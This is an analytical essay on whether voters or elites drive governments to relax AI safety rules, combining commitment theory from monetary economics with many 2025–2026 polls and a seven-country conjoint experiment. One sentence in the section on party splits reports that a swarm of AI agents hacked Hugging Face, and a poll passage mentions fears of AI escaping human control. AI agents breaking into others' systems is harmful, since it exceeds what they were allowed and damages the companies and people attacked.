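# Who pushes governments to relax AI safety rules: voters or elites?

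## The case for keeping AI rules away from elections, and the assumption it makes

In October 2025 a Gallup poll found that 80% of Americans favoured rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development, according to the essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. Earlier that year the US government had renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and given it the new task of protecting American technology from burdensome foreign regulation (Kraus, 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*).

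AI safety rules are legal duties meant to make AI systems less dangerous, such as testing a model before release or letting outsiders audit it. Many apply only to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. According to Kraus, in the first half of 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability, the British government kept delaying its AI legislation, and the US Congress considered banning most state AI laws without passing federal ones to replace them. All three are examples of relaxation, which here means repealing, delaying, narrowing, blocking or dropping a safety rule, even one that a government had only promised or proposed. The American proposal was also an example of preemption, in which a national law or order prevents states from making or enforcing their own rules.

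Some scholars and policy writers conclude that elected politicians should not have day-to-day control of AI rules. They propose insulating the rules through fixed terms for regulators, protection from dismissal, or a supermajority requirement for any change. The usual model is the US Federal Reserve. According to an article in Lawfare, it is funded by interest from government securities instead of money from Congress, and its leaders serve staggered 14-year terms and cannot be dismissed without cause. Jamison (2026), in *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation*, treats independence as a bundle of features that absorb political pressure to varying degrees, and points out that no agency has all of them. Even an insulated agency can normally have its authority revoked, and *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) attributes the success of existing delegation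 to the power of a legislature or electorate to monitor the agency, judge its work and take the authority back.

Whether AI rules need this protection depends a good deal on whom they need protecting from.

### How the argument runs

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as credible when others believe that whoever made it will follow through. They usually believe this because breaking the commitment later would be difficult or would hurt whoever made it. The argument for keeping AI rules away from elections is that an elected government, left to itself, cannot make a credible commitment about AI.

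Suppose a government announces strict rules for frontier AI. The rules immediately add paperwork and delay product launches, while their benefit is an accident that does not happen. Loosening them may bring new products and investment within months, and any added danger may take years to show. As an election approaches, ministers who want to keep their seats can offer voters the visible gains now and leave the harm to their successors, so they loosen the rules.

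Developers can anticipate this. A company that expects the rules to last two years will spend less on safety staff and testing than one that expects them to last twenty, so the rules become less effective before anyone repeals them. Because developers act on how long they expect the rules to last, this is a commitment problem, and a sincere announcement that the rules will stay does not help.

The argument has good support on the timing of costs and benefits. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, observed that when governments try to regulate future technologies, the costs come early and the benefits late, which makes these efforts unpopular and easy to organise against. Leicht also faulted safety advocates for failing to protect the Biden administration's executive order on AI from hostile politics. But Leicht's lesson was mostly about sequence, that advocates might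 have done better to build up and safeguard the AI safety institutes than to push for binding rules so early.

### The monetary original

Economists worked out this argument for inflation, but *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) introduced it with the example of a flood plain. The best outcome is that nobody builds there. If a government announced that it would never pay for levees, and people believed it, they would stay away. But once houses stand on the plain, building levees becomes the better policy. People know this, so they build houses, and the army engineers then build the dams and levees. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The policy that is best to announce now is no longer the one the government wants to carry out later.

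Workers and firms agree wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, firms hire, and unemployment falls. A government that promised stable prices therefore has a reason to create surprise inflation once the wage contracts are in place. Barro and Gordon, in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model* (1983, reprinted in 2019), added that a policymaker cannot systematically surprise people who understand its aims.

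Baddeley (2019), in *Behavioural Macroeconomic Policy*, gives Barro and Gordon's version of the government's loss function as (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ). π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expect, a is the weight on the harm from inflation, and b is the weight on the gain from surprise inflation. The example below uses a = 1 and b = 4, with inflation in percent.

| People expect | Government delivers | Cost |
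|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 0% | 4% | −8 (a gain) |
| 4% | 4% | 8 |
| 4% | 0% | 16 |

Whatever inflation people expect, the government's loss is smallest at b/a, which here is 4%. People work this out, expect 4% and get it. Because the inflation doesn't surprise them, it creates no extra jobs, and the country bears a loss of 8. With a binding promise of stable prices, the loss would have been zero.

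Kenneth Rogoff's 1985 remedy was to delegate monetary policy to an independent central bank run by someone who dislikes inflation more than the public does, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) explains. If that banker has a = 2, inflation is 2%, and the loss, measured by the public's own weights, falls from 8 to 2. A fixed rule of zero inflation would do better still in this toy economy, but real economies suffer shocks, and a banker with some discretion can respond to them. Barro and Gordon found that fear of losing credibility can also hold a policymaker to some rules, with results better than under full discretion but worse than under the ideal rule. Central bank reforms in New Zealand, Sweden and Britain drew heavily on this literature.

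The original theory does not involve impatient voters. The Academy notes that the result does not depend on any conflict of aims between a government and its citizens, and Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, notes that Kydland and Prescott showed it for a society of identical households. The theory does not need short-sighted politicians either. Kydland and Prescott wrote that their policymaker takes the whole future into account and still goes wrong, because nothing makes later policymakers consider how their choices affect what people decide today. Later work added conflicts between voters and policymakers. A common defence of central banks is that politicians facing an election will be tempted to overheat the economy (an opinion column in The Blaze summarises this argument before attacking it). That defence adds a claim about elections that the 1977 paper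 did not need.

So a government might relax an AI rule against its own earlier judgment even if nobody pressed it to. The electoral argument leads to the same remedy as the monetary one, but it depends on a further premise.

### Who has carried it over to AI

Few writers have applied the full argument to AI with voters as the source of the pressure. Writers have instead made related arguments, mostly in 2025 and 2026, that place the danger elsewhere.

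Mukunda (2026), a lecturer in leadership at Yale, comes closest to this conclusion in the column *AI has no future without credible regulation*. Mukunda argues that the case for an expert regulator insulated from politics is even stronger in AI than in monetary policy, and fears rules that change every four years or whenever a president influenced by donors wants them to. Elections matter in this account because they replace the people in charge, while the public itself, according to Mukunda, wants a referee.

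Mukunda wrote a month after the Supreme Court ruled, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, that presidents may fire the heads of independent agencies at will, except at the Federal Reserve. Other American authors responded by looking for independence outside government. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, proposed a federally supervised industry body modeled on the one that polices stockbrokers. Its board members would serve staggered terms of more than four years as protection from "partisan whiplash". Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, preferred independent auditors and warned of unchecked executive power, which can tighten the rules for one company as easily as loosen them for another. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, saw industry funding and absorption by the intelligence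 agencies as the dangers to independence.

The political economist Steven Callander describes the most similar mechanism in *Regulating AI* (2025). Policymakers do not yet know which rules are right, and they learn as the industry grows. But growth also gives the industry political power, and by the time policymakers know the right rules, it may be strong enough to block them. Among Callander's remedies is a familiar one, an independent agency that a legislature can overrule only with difficulty, for instance through a supermajority. Callander warns that such an agency could be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the industry it oversees at the public's expense. Voters are barely a source of pressure in this account. A politician can ignore those who do not know about an issue, or whose vote does not depend on it, and listen to groups that can deliver votes through money, organisation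 or a sympathetic message.

Others use the idea of commitment differently. Jamison wants governments bound not to impose new burdens on firms that have already made investments they cannot recover. This is close to the reverse of the safety case, because the feared change is a stricter rule. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) treats regulation as a commitment device between developers, who may each prefer to invest in safety if the others must too.

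A formal model in *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) casts some doubt on whether regulators need to be bound at all. In the model, a regulator faces a firm that knows more about its technology and cares less about the harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo favor a cap on how far the technology may scale in each period, which moves as the regulator learns. Of the policies that give the best guarantee in the worst case, this is the only one the regulator would follow without any commitment, because at every date the cap equals what the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology directly. The model's regulator wants what is best for society and faces no election or lobby, so the result has no bearing on outside pressure. But it does mean that some loosening is a sensible response to good news, and that a change in a rule is not by itself evidence that somebody pushed for it.

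### The premise, and four places the pressure could come from

The case for insulating AI rules from elections rests on the empirical claim that pressure to relax them reaches government through voters. Elections can affect AI rules without this being true. A party may win on the cost of living and then repeal a safety rule that most of its own voters liked, or a candidate may avoid talking about AI for fear of a hostile donor. In both cases an election changed the rule, though voters didn't ask for it. If the claim is false, there may still be other reasons to insulate AI rules from elections.

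Besides voters, at least three kinds of elites, meaning people with unusual influence over policy, could push governments to relax AI rules. Companies and investors stand to earn more under lighter rules. Security officials may fear that rules will slow their country down against a rival. Politicians, advisers and recognised experts may believe, without prompting from companies or the military, that regulation is premature or harmful. In explaining the retreat of 2025, Kraus listed the Trump administration's influence first, followed by geopolitical competition, industry pressure and AI's growing record of success. Public opinion plays only a small part in that explanation, in the form of survey evidence of rising optimism about AI products in some countries.

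Each source, if it were the main one, would leave different traces.

| Main source | In polls | In records of decisions | In elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | Many people want looser rules, or come to want them when they hear the cost, before the government acts | Politicians cite constituents or private polling; relaxation clusters before elections | Candidates gain by promising looser rules; ballot measures for strict rules fail |
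| Companies and investors | Most people favour the rules but few vote on them | Company requests come before the change, and the new text resembles them | Industry money opposes candidates who back rules, often with advertisements on other subjects |
| Security officials | No particular pattern, though fear of a foreign rival may move some answers | Officials give reasons of defence or rivalry; exemptions favour military use | Changes follow foreign events more closely than the electoral calendar |
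| Other political and expert elites | Elites want looser rules than the public does; party supporters may shift after their leaders do | Change follows new ministers or advisers, with little sign of an outside request | Rules change after a handover of power although AI barely featured in the campaign |

The rows overlap in practice, partly because some people belong in more than one. David Sacks belongs in two because he is a venture capitalist and led the White House drive for preemption.

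### What the evidence can settle

Polls are the most direct test of the premise. If large majorities oppose relaxing the rules, it is hard to maintain that voters are demanding it. But polls measure opinion, and politicians respond to salience, which is how much an issue counts when people decide how to vote. Someone can support strict AI rules for years without ever basing a vote on them. Poll answers also depend on whether the question mentions the rules' drawbacks. Conjoint experiments, surveys in which people choose between proposals with randomly varied features, are more informative. They let researchers measure how much support a rule loses when it comes with, say, slower growth, though the choices are still hypothetical.

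Ministers and chief executives seldom fill in questionnaires, so researchers studying elites often survey people with high education, income and occupational status instead. Their answers give some indication of the views of the class from which officials come, but are poor evidence of what a particular official did.

Records of decisions, such as consultation responses, drafts and meeting logs, can show who asked for what and when, but they are weaker evidence of whether the requests had any effect. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) reports an analysis by Love of 854 US federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. A company may therefore have achieved nothing even if an agency quotes its comment, and private lobbying may leave no record. Even a close match between a request and the final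 rule does not prove capture, because the request may have had merit or officials may have had the same idea themselves.

Records also leave out what politicians expect from voters. A minister may loosen a rule without being asked, expecting voters to be grateful for the growth two years later. Polls would then show that the public opposed the change, and the files would contain no request for it, but the electoral argument would still be right. This version of the argument is the hardest to rule out. The best check is probably the timing of the change, together with what politicians say they were afraid of.

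Unlike polls, election results show how people act when something is at stake. But a vote for a candidate covers many issues at once, so a candidate backed by AI companies may win for reasons unrelated to AI. A super PAC is a US committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Its spending is good evidence of what its donors want, but little evidence of what voters want. Ballot measures are better evidence of voters' views because they put a single question to the electorate, though that question is usually local and rarely about the safety of frontier models.

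## What opinion polls find about AI rules

Few Americans tell pollsters that the government regulates AI too much. In February and March 2026, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 adult citizens whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 65% said too little, 26% about the right amount and 8% too much. The argument that voters push governments to relax AI rules depends on a good number of them wanting looser rules, and people with that view could answer "too much" to this question.

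Polls that word the question differently also find that few people want looser AI rules. In *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026), released in April, the survey company Verasight reports that 57% of 2,840 registered voters wanted significant government regulation of AI, 34% some and 9% minimal. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April and found that 48% thought AI should be much more regulated and 27% somewhat more. In October, 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

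In a Fox News (2026) poll of 1,002 registered voters, conducted jointly by a Democratic and a Republican firm on 15–18 May, 40% said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation and 37% said it was very urgent. These answers are weaker evidence of support for strict rules than they look, because someone who wants Congress to override strict state laws can also call the matter urgent. But four in five of the same voters wanted regulation to put the public interest ahead of innovation, so probably not many called it urgent for that reason.

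Most polls sample all adults, but the electoral argument is about people who vote. Verasight matched its respondents to commercial voter files, which record who turned out. It found that 59% of those who had voted in the 2024 general election wanted significant regulation, compared with 50% of those who had not. The figure was 71% among people who had voted in a primary. Polls of all adults may therefore understate voters' support for AI regulation.

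Age could explain part of that gap, since older people vote more. In the Fox poll, 84% of voters aged 65 and over thought regulation was urgent, against 69% of those under 30. But a second Annenberg survey, which the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports in full, found hardly any difference by age. In that survey, 74% of adults under 30 and 70% of those 65 and over said the government had done too little.

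Most people who use AI heavily want more regulation, even though they might be the first to benefit from faster releases. They are slightly less keen on it than other people. In Annenberg's second survey, 63% of heavy users said the government had done too little and 6% said it had done too much. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI and Data Centers* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports a University of Southern California (USC) survey of 2,980 Americans in October 2026, in which 73% of daily users and 76% of all respondents thought the government was doing too little.

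### Trends and party splits

Annenberg asked its question again in June and July 2026, mostly of the same people. The share answering "too little" rose from 65% to 68%, a change too small to distinguish from sampling error, and "too much" stayed at 8%. Over the same months, opposition to new data centres in respondents' own areas rose from 49% to 61%, so the survey could detect a large shift in opinion. Navigator Research found that the share wanting more regulation rose six points between December 2025 and October 2026.

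In July, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Some of the support in the September and October polls may therefore be alarm that will fade. But the spring polls, taken before the hack, had already found clear majorities for more regulation.

Longer trends are harder to establish. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) reviewed surveys from around the world in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, and knew of no comprehensive, long-running tracker of American attitudes to AI. One international survey in their review that repeated its question found that support for regulation rose between 2020 and 2022, from 57% to 66% in the United States and from 66% to 80% in Britain. These figures can't be combined with Annenberg's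 to show a longer trend, because the questions differ.

In nearly every poll, majorities of both American parties want more AI regulation, and support is usually higher among Democrats. The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY* (2026) summarises a September CNN poll that fits this pattern. But in a March Vanderbilt University poll, slightly more Republicans than Democrats favoured regulating AI, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026). The table also includes a June poll by the AI Policy Institute, a Washington group, which the Miami Herald reported.

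| Poll (2026) | Answer counted | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Gap between parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, June–July | Government has done too little | 80% | 61% | 58% | 22 |
| CNN, September | Federal government has not done enough | 85% | 67% | 63% | 22 |
| USC, October | Government is doing too little | 86% | 72% | 68% | 18 |
| Navigator Research, October | Want more regulation | 74% | 56% | 61% | 13 |
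| AI Policy Institute, June | Support formal review of the most advanced models | 76% | 63% | 64% | 12 |
| Verasight, April | Want significant regulation | 65% | 53% | 54% | 11 |
| Vanderbilt, March | Favour regulating AI | 56% | n/a | 61% | −5 |

The gap between the parties is widest, at 18 to 22 points, when pollsters ask people to rate what the government has done, and is 13 points or less when they ask what it should do. The most likely reason is that the president is a Republican. Democrats who say the government has done too little about AI may partly be expressing disapproval of Donald Trump, while Republicans who want stricter rules may hesitate to criticise him. If so, answers to the "too little" questions exaggerate how far apart the parties are on the rules themselves.

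The figures for independents are less reliable, because these samples include few independents and pollsters classify them differently. Annenberg reported in its spring release that 72% of independents answered "too little", but its later tables for the same survey show 61%.

AI regulation also divides Americans less than older issues do. In the spring, Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled each of eight policy areas better or worse than Trump. On AI regulation, 24% answered "about the same", the largest share for any of the eight. Answers still differed widely by party, with 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans saying Harris would have done better, but that gap was the smallest of the eight.

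### Britain and the European Union

British polls also find support for stricter AI rules, by larger margins. In a September 2023 survey that Dreksler and colleagues cite, 60% of respondents thought their government was doing too little to regulate AI and 3% thought it was doing too much. The most detailed recent evidence comes from a late 2025 survey of 1,928 adults by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that argues for stronger AI regulation. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports that 89% thought it important that AI be regulated independently and 1% thought it not at all important. It also reports that 82% wanted mandatory safety testing and 89% wanted the government or regulators to be able to halt the use of harmful tools.

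Parker, an associate director at the institute, wrote the article to criticise the government for drifting towards lighter rules, and so chose the results as an advocate. In the institute's 2024 survey, 72% of respondents said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2022/3, though this is weaker than demanding a law. Parker gives no results by party, so the article doesn't show whether British voters divide over AI rules as American voters do.

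The nearest equivalent for the European Union as a whole is Eurobarometer, the European Commission's survey programme. Its February 2025 report on AI and the future of work found that 84% of Europeans thought AI in the workplace needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. This figure is not comparable with Annenberg's 65% or the Ada Lovelace Institute's 89%, because careful management could mean a company's internal policy as well as a law, and privacy at work is a very different issue from the testing of frontier models.

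A proper comparison of the United States, Britain and the EU would require asking the same question, in the same words, in all three over several years. Dreksler and colleagues found that pollsters rarely do this. They name a German project, MeMo:KI, and three British government surveys as the closest to long-term tracking. The conclusion that voters are not asking for looser rules is therefore much better supported for the United States and Britain than for the EU, where the rules that governments might relax are more extensive.

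### How these polls can mislead

Many people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer puts to them, which survey researchers call agreement bias. In a University of Maryland survey on a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, respondents read arguments for and against the treaty. Between 74% and 81% found the arguments in favour convincing, and between 60% and 64% found the arguments against convincing. This may reflect agreement bias, but people can also see merit on both sides. Either way, a pollster who presented only one set of arguments could have reported a majority for either position.

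Several of the Ada Lovelace Institute's questions asked people whether they agreed with a statement in favour of caution. People tend to agree with statements put to them, so this wording probably raised measured support for caution. This bias can't explain all the results, because only 38% agreed with a statement that accepted lighter rules to keep up with other countries. The international survey that Dreksler and colleagues cite asked people whether they agreed that AI regulation is not needed. The same bias would have lowered measured support for regulation there, but 71% of respondents worldwide still disagreed.

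Measured support for AI rules depends heavily on a poll's wording. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), a September survey of 1,202 adults, found that 91% thought it very or somewhat important that the United States establish "guardrails" for AI. In Verasight's poll, 57% wanted "significant" regulation and another 34% wanted "some" regulation, which also adds up to 91%. The two polls may have found much the same opinions, and the headline figure depends on how much regulation a person must want to be counted as a supporter.

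Some poll questions combine two issues. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports that 81% of American voters think it essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. A voter who cares about only one of the two would still say yes.

Sponsors with a cause can choose the wording, the sample and the results they publicise. Demand Progress (2025), a campaign group, asked only Democrats whether their party's leaders should support a bill to stop states regulating AI, after telling them that Donald Trump and some Republicans in Congress were its main backers. The answers are a poor measure of what Democrats think about preemption. In the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026), a January release, an official of the allied AI Policy Network cited the institute's figures as the reason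 the country needed AI legislation now. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, commissioned by an organisation that Alex Bores launched, a politician whom the AI industry had spent money to defeat. Voters of both parties wanted the public rather than Silicon Valley billionaires to decide AI's future, but few people would side with billionaires in a question worded like that.

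Sponsorship still doesn't explain the overall pattern well. Fox News, two universities and a commercial pollster with no obvious stake in AI safety found that majorities want more regulation, and Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* put support for government regulation at nearly two thirds of voters in September 2026. But most of these questions are about adding rules. Fewer are about repealing or delaying a particular existing rule, which is what relaxation usually involves. Someone who tells a pollster that the government does too little might not notice or mind if it postponed a reporting deadline.

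People also form opinions on the spot. In Annenberg's spring survey, a third of respondents were not sure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on AI, although that was the main question in the fight over preemption. Only 1% were unsure whether the government had regulated too little. This suggests that many people generally want more control over AI but have not thought about who should exercise it, or how.

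Annenberg could partly test how firm such opinions are, because it interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. For four questions about AI, it calculated the correlation between people's first and second answers, where 1 would mean perfect consistency and 0 no relation. The correlations ranged from 0.55 for data centres to 0.66 for how often people used AI, with 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country. People's use of AI can change in four months, so some of the change in their answers is real. People were clearly not answering at random, though many changed their answers. Annenberg gives no such figure for the regulation question.

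People may also mean different things by "regulation". Annenberg asked about AI's likely effect on 13 areas of life over the next ten years. Respondents were most negative about personal privacy and data security, where 69% expected harm, followed by children's safety online (61%) and jobs (58%). None of the 13 areas was a catastrophic accident or loss of control. Someone who wants much more regulation may mean a ban on chatbots for children, which would not affect the testing of frontier models. Support varied with the stated purpose of regulation in an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports 68% support for regulation to ensure public safety and 61% for regulation to ensure economic stability.

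### Rules for frontier models

A few polls cover rules for the most powerful systems. Verasight asked 1,690 adults on 18–19 June 2026 whether they supported or opposed each of several rules, and released the results in July as *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). It found that 89% supported requiring companies to publish safety-test results for their most powerful systems, and 89% supported requiring independent review of those systems before deployment. Letting the federal government block the release of a system found to pose a risk had 80% support.

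These figures are higher than most for regulation in general, but they probably overstate the difference. The four answers Verasight reports run from strong support to strong opposition and add up to 100%, with nobody undecided. It is also easy to support blocking a system "found to pose a risk", because the question assumes the risk has already been established. The AI Policy Institute's poll of 1,007 likely voters, taken a week earlier, found 68% in favour of a similar idea, a formal government review of the most advanced models before wide release. That is 21 points below Verasight's result for independent review, even though a high number would help the institute's wider campaign. The different samples and answer options may explain some of the gap. The wording may also contribute, since the institute's question described a review process created by the government, while Verasight's described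 a review carried out by an independent third party.

Banning AI systems has less support than testing them. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that just over half of American voters in an October study opposed companies building superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people.

Fear of catastrophe is widespread, though it isn't the main worry for most people. Quinnipiac found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Both fears are reasons to test frontier models, because tests can check whether a model would help someone build a weapon and whether it would escape human control. In a Navigator Research poll,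 44% put safety and security among their top two concerns, more than any other category. But that category included scams and cyberattacks as well as threats to humanity, so it is unclear how many respondents were thinking of fraud.

There is broad support for the principle of frontier safety rules, but little sign that the public follows the details. Verasight asked whether people trusted the US government or Anthropic more to judge the safety of a particular Anthropic model, and 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Asked who should generally have the final say when the government and a company disagree about safety, 49% said the government, 16% said the company, and 35% were not sure. A government that quietly narrowed a frontier safety rule might therefore face no protest from people who had told a pollster they supported it.

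### Whom people trust to regulate

People can want more regulation without trusting the government to provide it. In the USC survey, 71% of Americans did not trust large technology companies at all to act in society's interest when developing data centres, and 59% said the same of the national government. In September, AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults which party would handle AI better. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. A Fox News poll found that voters had little confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly.

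Poll answers vary even more on who should oversee AI than on regulation in general. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 28% of voters chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. In Fox's May 2026 poll, where people could give several bodies a great deal of responsibility, 54% gave it to the industry and 51% to the federal government. In Verasight's April survey, 43% said companies should be primarily responsible for AI safety, 28% said the government and 26% said an independent body.

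Those results may mean that people hold companies responsible for safety but still want a public authority to inspect them, as they might with a carmaker and its brakes. A company lobbyist could cite the results as support for self-regulation, but lack of trust in the companies makes the first reading more likely. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports that most of the 1,277 adults in a September Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards.

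Bodies at some distance from politicians get more support. Navigator Research let people pick the three entities they trusted most to regulate AI. Independent experts outside both government and industry came first with 48%, followed by 33% for a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration and 21% for AI companies. MediaPost's *Poll: Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reports that 74% of voters in the autumn Harvard CAPS/Harris poll wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reports strong support among voters in political battlegrounds for a new federal agency and a government-designed safety test.

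"Independent" and "bipartisan" are attractive words, and people who favor a regulator described that way don't necessarily support fixed terms or protection from dismissal for its officials. A bipartisan agency might still depend on Congress for its budget every year. But much of the public appears to like the idea of a regulator that politicians do not run, which fits poorly with the claim that insulating the regulator from politicians would protect AI rules from the public.

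Britons have similar doubts. In a survey that Dreksler and colleagues cite, 68% of British adults had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. Among the Ada Lovelace Institute's respondents, 84% were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI. Those people also fear that their government will be too soft on AI, but they expect the pressure to come from companies.

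## Whether support survives when safety has a price

People can tell a pollster that AI needs more regulation without giving anything up. This is consistent with the electoral argument, in which support is expected to fade once safety involves a tradeoff. Researchers can test part of that claim by including a tradeoff in the question, such as slower progress or a Chinese lead in AI, and seeing how many people still choose the rules.

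### Safety against innovation in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report a conjoint experiment from December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, Britain, China, Germany, India, South Africa and the United States. They recruited at least 2,000 people in each country through online panels. Participants first answered general questions, including how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. They then considered AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, in random order. A short text introduced each topic and described its promise and risks. The warfare text, for example, mentioned battlefield advantages as well as arms races and the laws of war.

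After each text, people compared three pairs of hypothetical proposals. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI. Either government authorities or technology firms would develop it, and it would apply either nationally or internationally. A computer drew these three features at random, so a respondent might choose between a national government proposal for safety and an international proposal from technology firms for innovation. People picked one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). With nine pairs per person, this produced 256,302 proposals to analyse.

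Because of the random draw, proposals for safety and proposals for innovation were alike, on average, in everything but their stated purpose. That purpose must be why people chose the safety proposals about 12 percentage points more often. The preferences for government over technology firms and for international over national rules were only about 3 points each.

A gap of 12 points looks small beside the majorities in ordinary polls, partly because it covers all pairs, including the roughly 43% in which both proposals had the same purpose and the choice revealed nothing about safety. In the other 57%, the exact overall gap of 12.5 points becomes about 22 points, so people chose safety over innovation roughly 61% of the time. Careless answers also pull the result towards an even split. Nearly two in five respondents failed a demanding attention check, and the preference for safety was slightly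 stronger among those who passed. Even so, respondents chose innovation over safety in a good share of these pairs.

The gap was about 12 points for the workplace and for policing, and 14 for warfare. There is no sign here that fear of a better-armed enemy made people less cautious about military AI. The differences between countries were much larger.

| Country | Gap in favour of safety (points) | Average agreement that AI requires regulation (1–7) |
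|---|---|---|
| Britain | 22.2 | 5.54 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.30 |
| United States | 16.8 | 5.40 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | 5.07 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | 5.28 |
| India | 3.0 | 4.77 |
| China | 1.3 | 5.59 |

In India and China the gap is not quite statistically significant, though it is significant without the survey weights. The Chinese estimate is precise, so the true gap is probably below 3 points. The Indian estimate is much less precise because a small number of less educated respondents carry very large weights, and the true gap could be anywhere from zero to about 6 points. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in both countries may care more about growth from technology. If they are right, a public can value growth as much as safety, and the electoral argument depends on something close to that. India is the more relevant case because Chinese leaders do not face competitive elections.

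China also had the highest average agreement that AI requires regulation. People can strongly favour regulation and still have almost no preference between rules that promote safety and rules that promote innovation, so the general questions in most polls are a poor guide to what people would give up.

People who thought AI risky or unpredictable, or expected it to harm them personally, preferred safety more strongly. Left-right ideology made little difference. The preference may therefore depend on experience. A few years of useful products without a serious accident could weaken it, and an accident could strengthen it.

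### Respondents with high status

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 people who had high education, high income and a managerial or professional job with 6,446 people who had none of these. The high-status group still leaned towards safety over innovation, but by 8.5 points less than the other group. Their preference for government over technology firms was 8.6 points larger. Across the whole sample, people with more education and income agreed more strongly that AI requires regulation. So high-status respondents supported regulation and wanted governments to run it, but they gave innovation more weight than other people did.

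If officials resemble this group, pressure to relax safety rules is more likely to start among them than among voters. But Lundgren and Tallberg call the comparison exploratory and did not plan it in advance. Indian and Chinese respondents are also probably overrepresented in the high-status group, since about 48% of the Indian sample and 35% of the Chinese sample counted as having a high income, against roughly 13% in Britain, Germany and the United States. Chinese respondents had the weakest preference for safety and the strongest preference for government, the same pattern as the high-status group. Lundgren and Tallberg describe no adjustment for country in this comparison, so nationality may account for part of both differences.

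According to the electoral argument, voters think in the short term. Lundgren and Tallberg instead see the public as taking the longer view, with a concern about risk that conflicts with short-term incentives to innovate. Their experiment supports this only up to a point, because respondents chose between two aims for regulation at no cost to themselves. Nobody had to accept slower growth or more expensive products to get the safer one.

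### Slower progress and a Chinese lead

American pollsters have stated the trade-off more openly. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports on Gallup's 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that promotes American technological competitiveness. In it, 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, 9% wanted the fastest possible development even with fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. The word "maintain" makes this one of the few questions about keeping rules instead of adding them, although Gallup did not say which rules it meant.

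In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. At least 59% of respondents therefore wanted both safety rules and a US lead. They did not have to choose between the two, because Gallup mentioned slower development in its question but not the possibility that another country would overtake the United States.

A Fox News poll in December 2025 asked registered voters whether they preferred careful AI development to manage the risks or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid development (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Most men, Republicans and voters aged 65 and over preferred careful development, but they were more likely to favor rapid development than women, Democrats and voters under 30.

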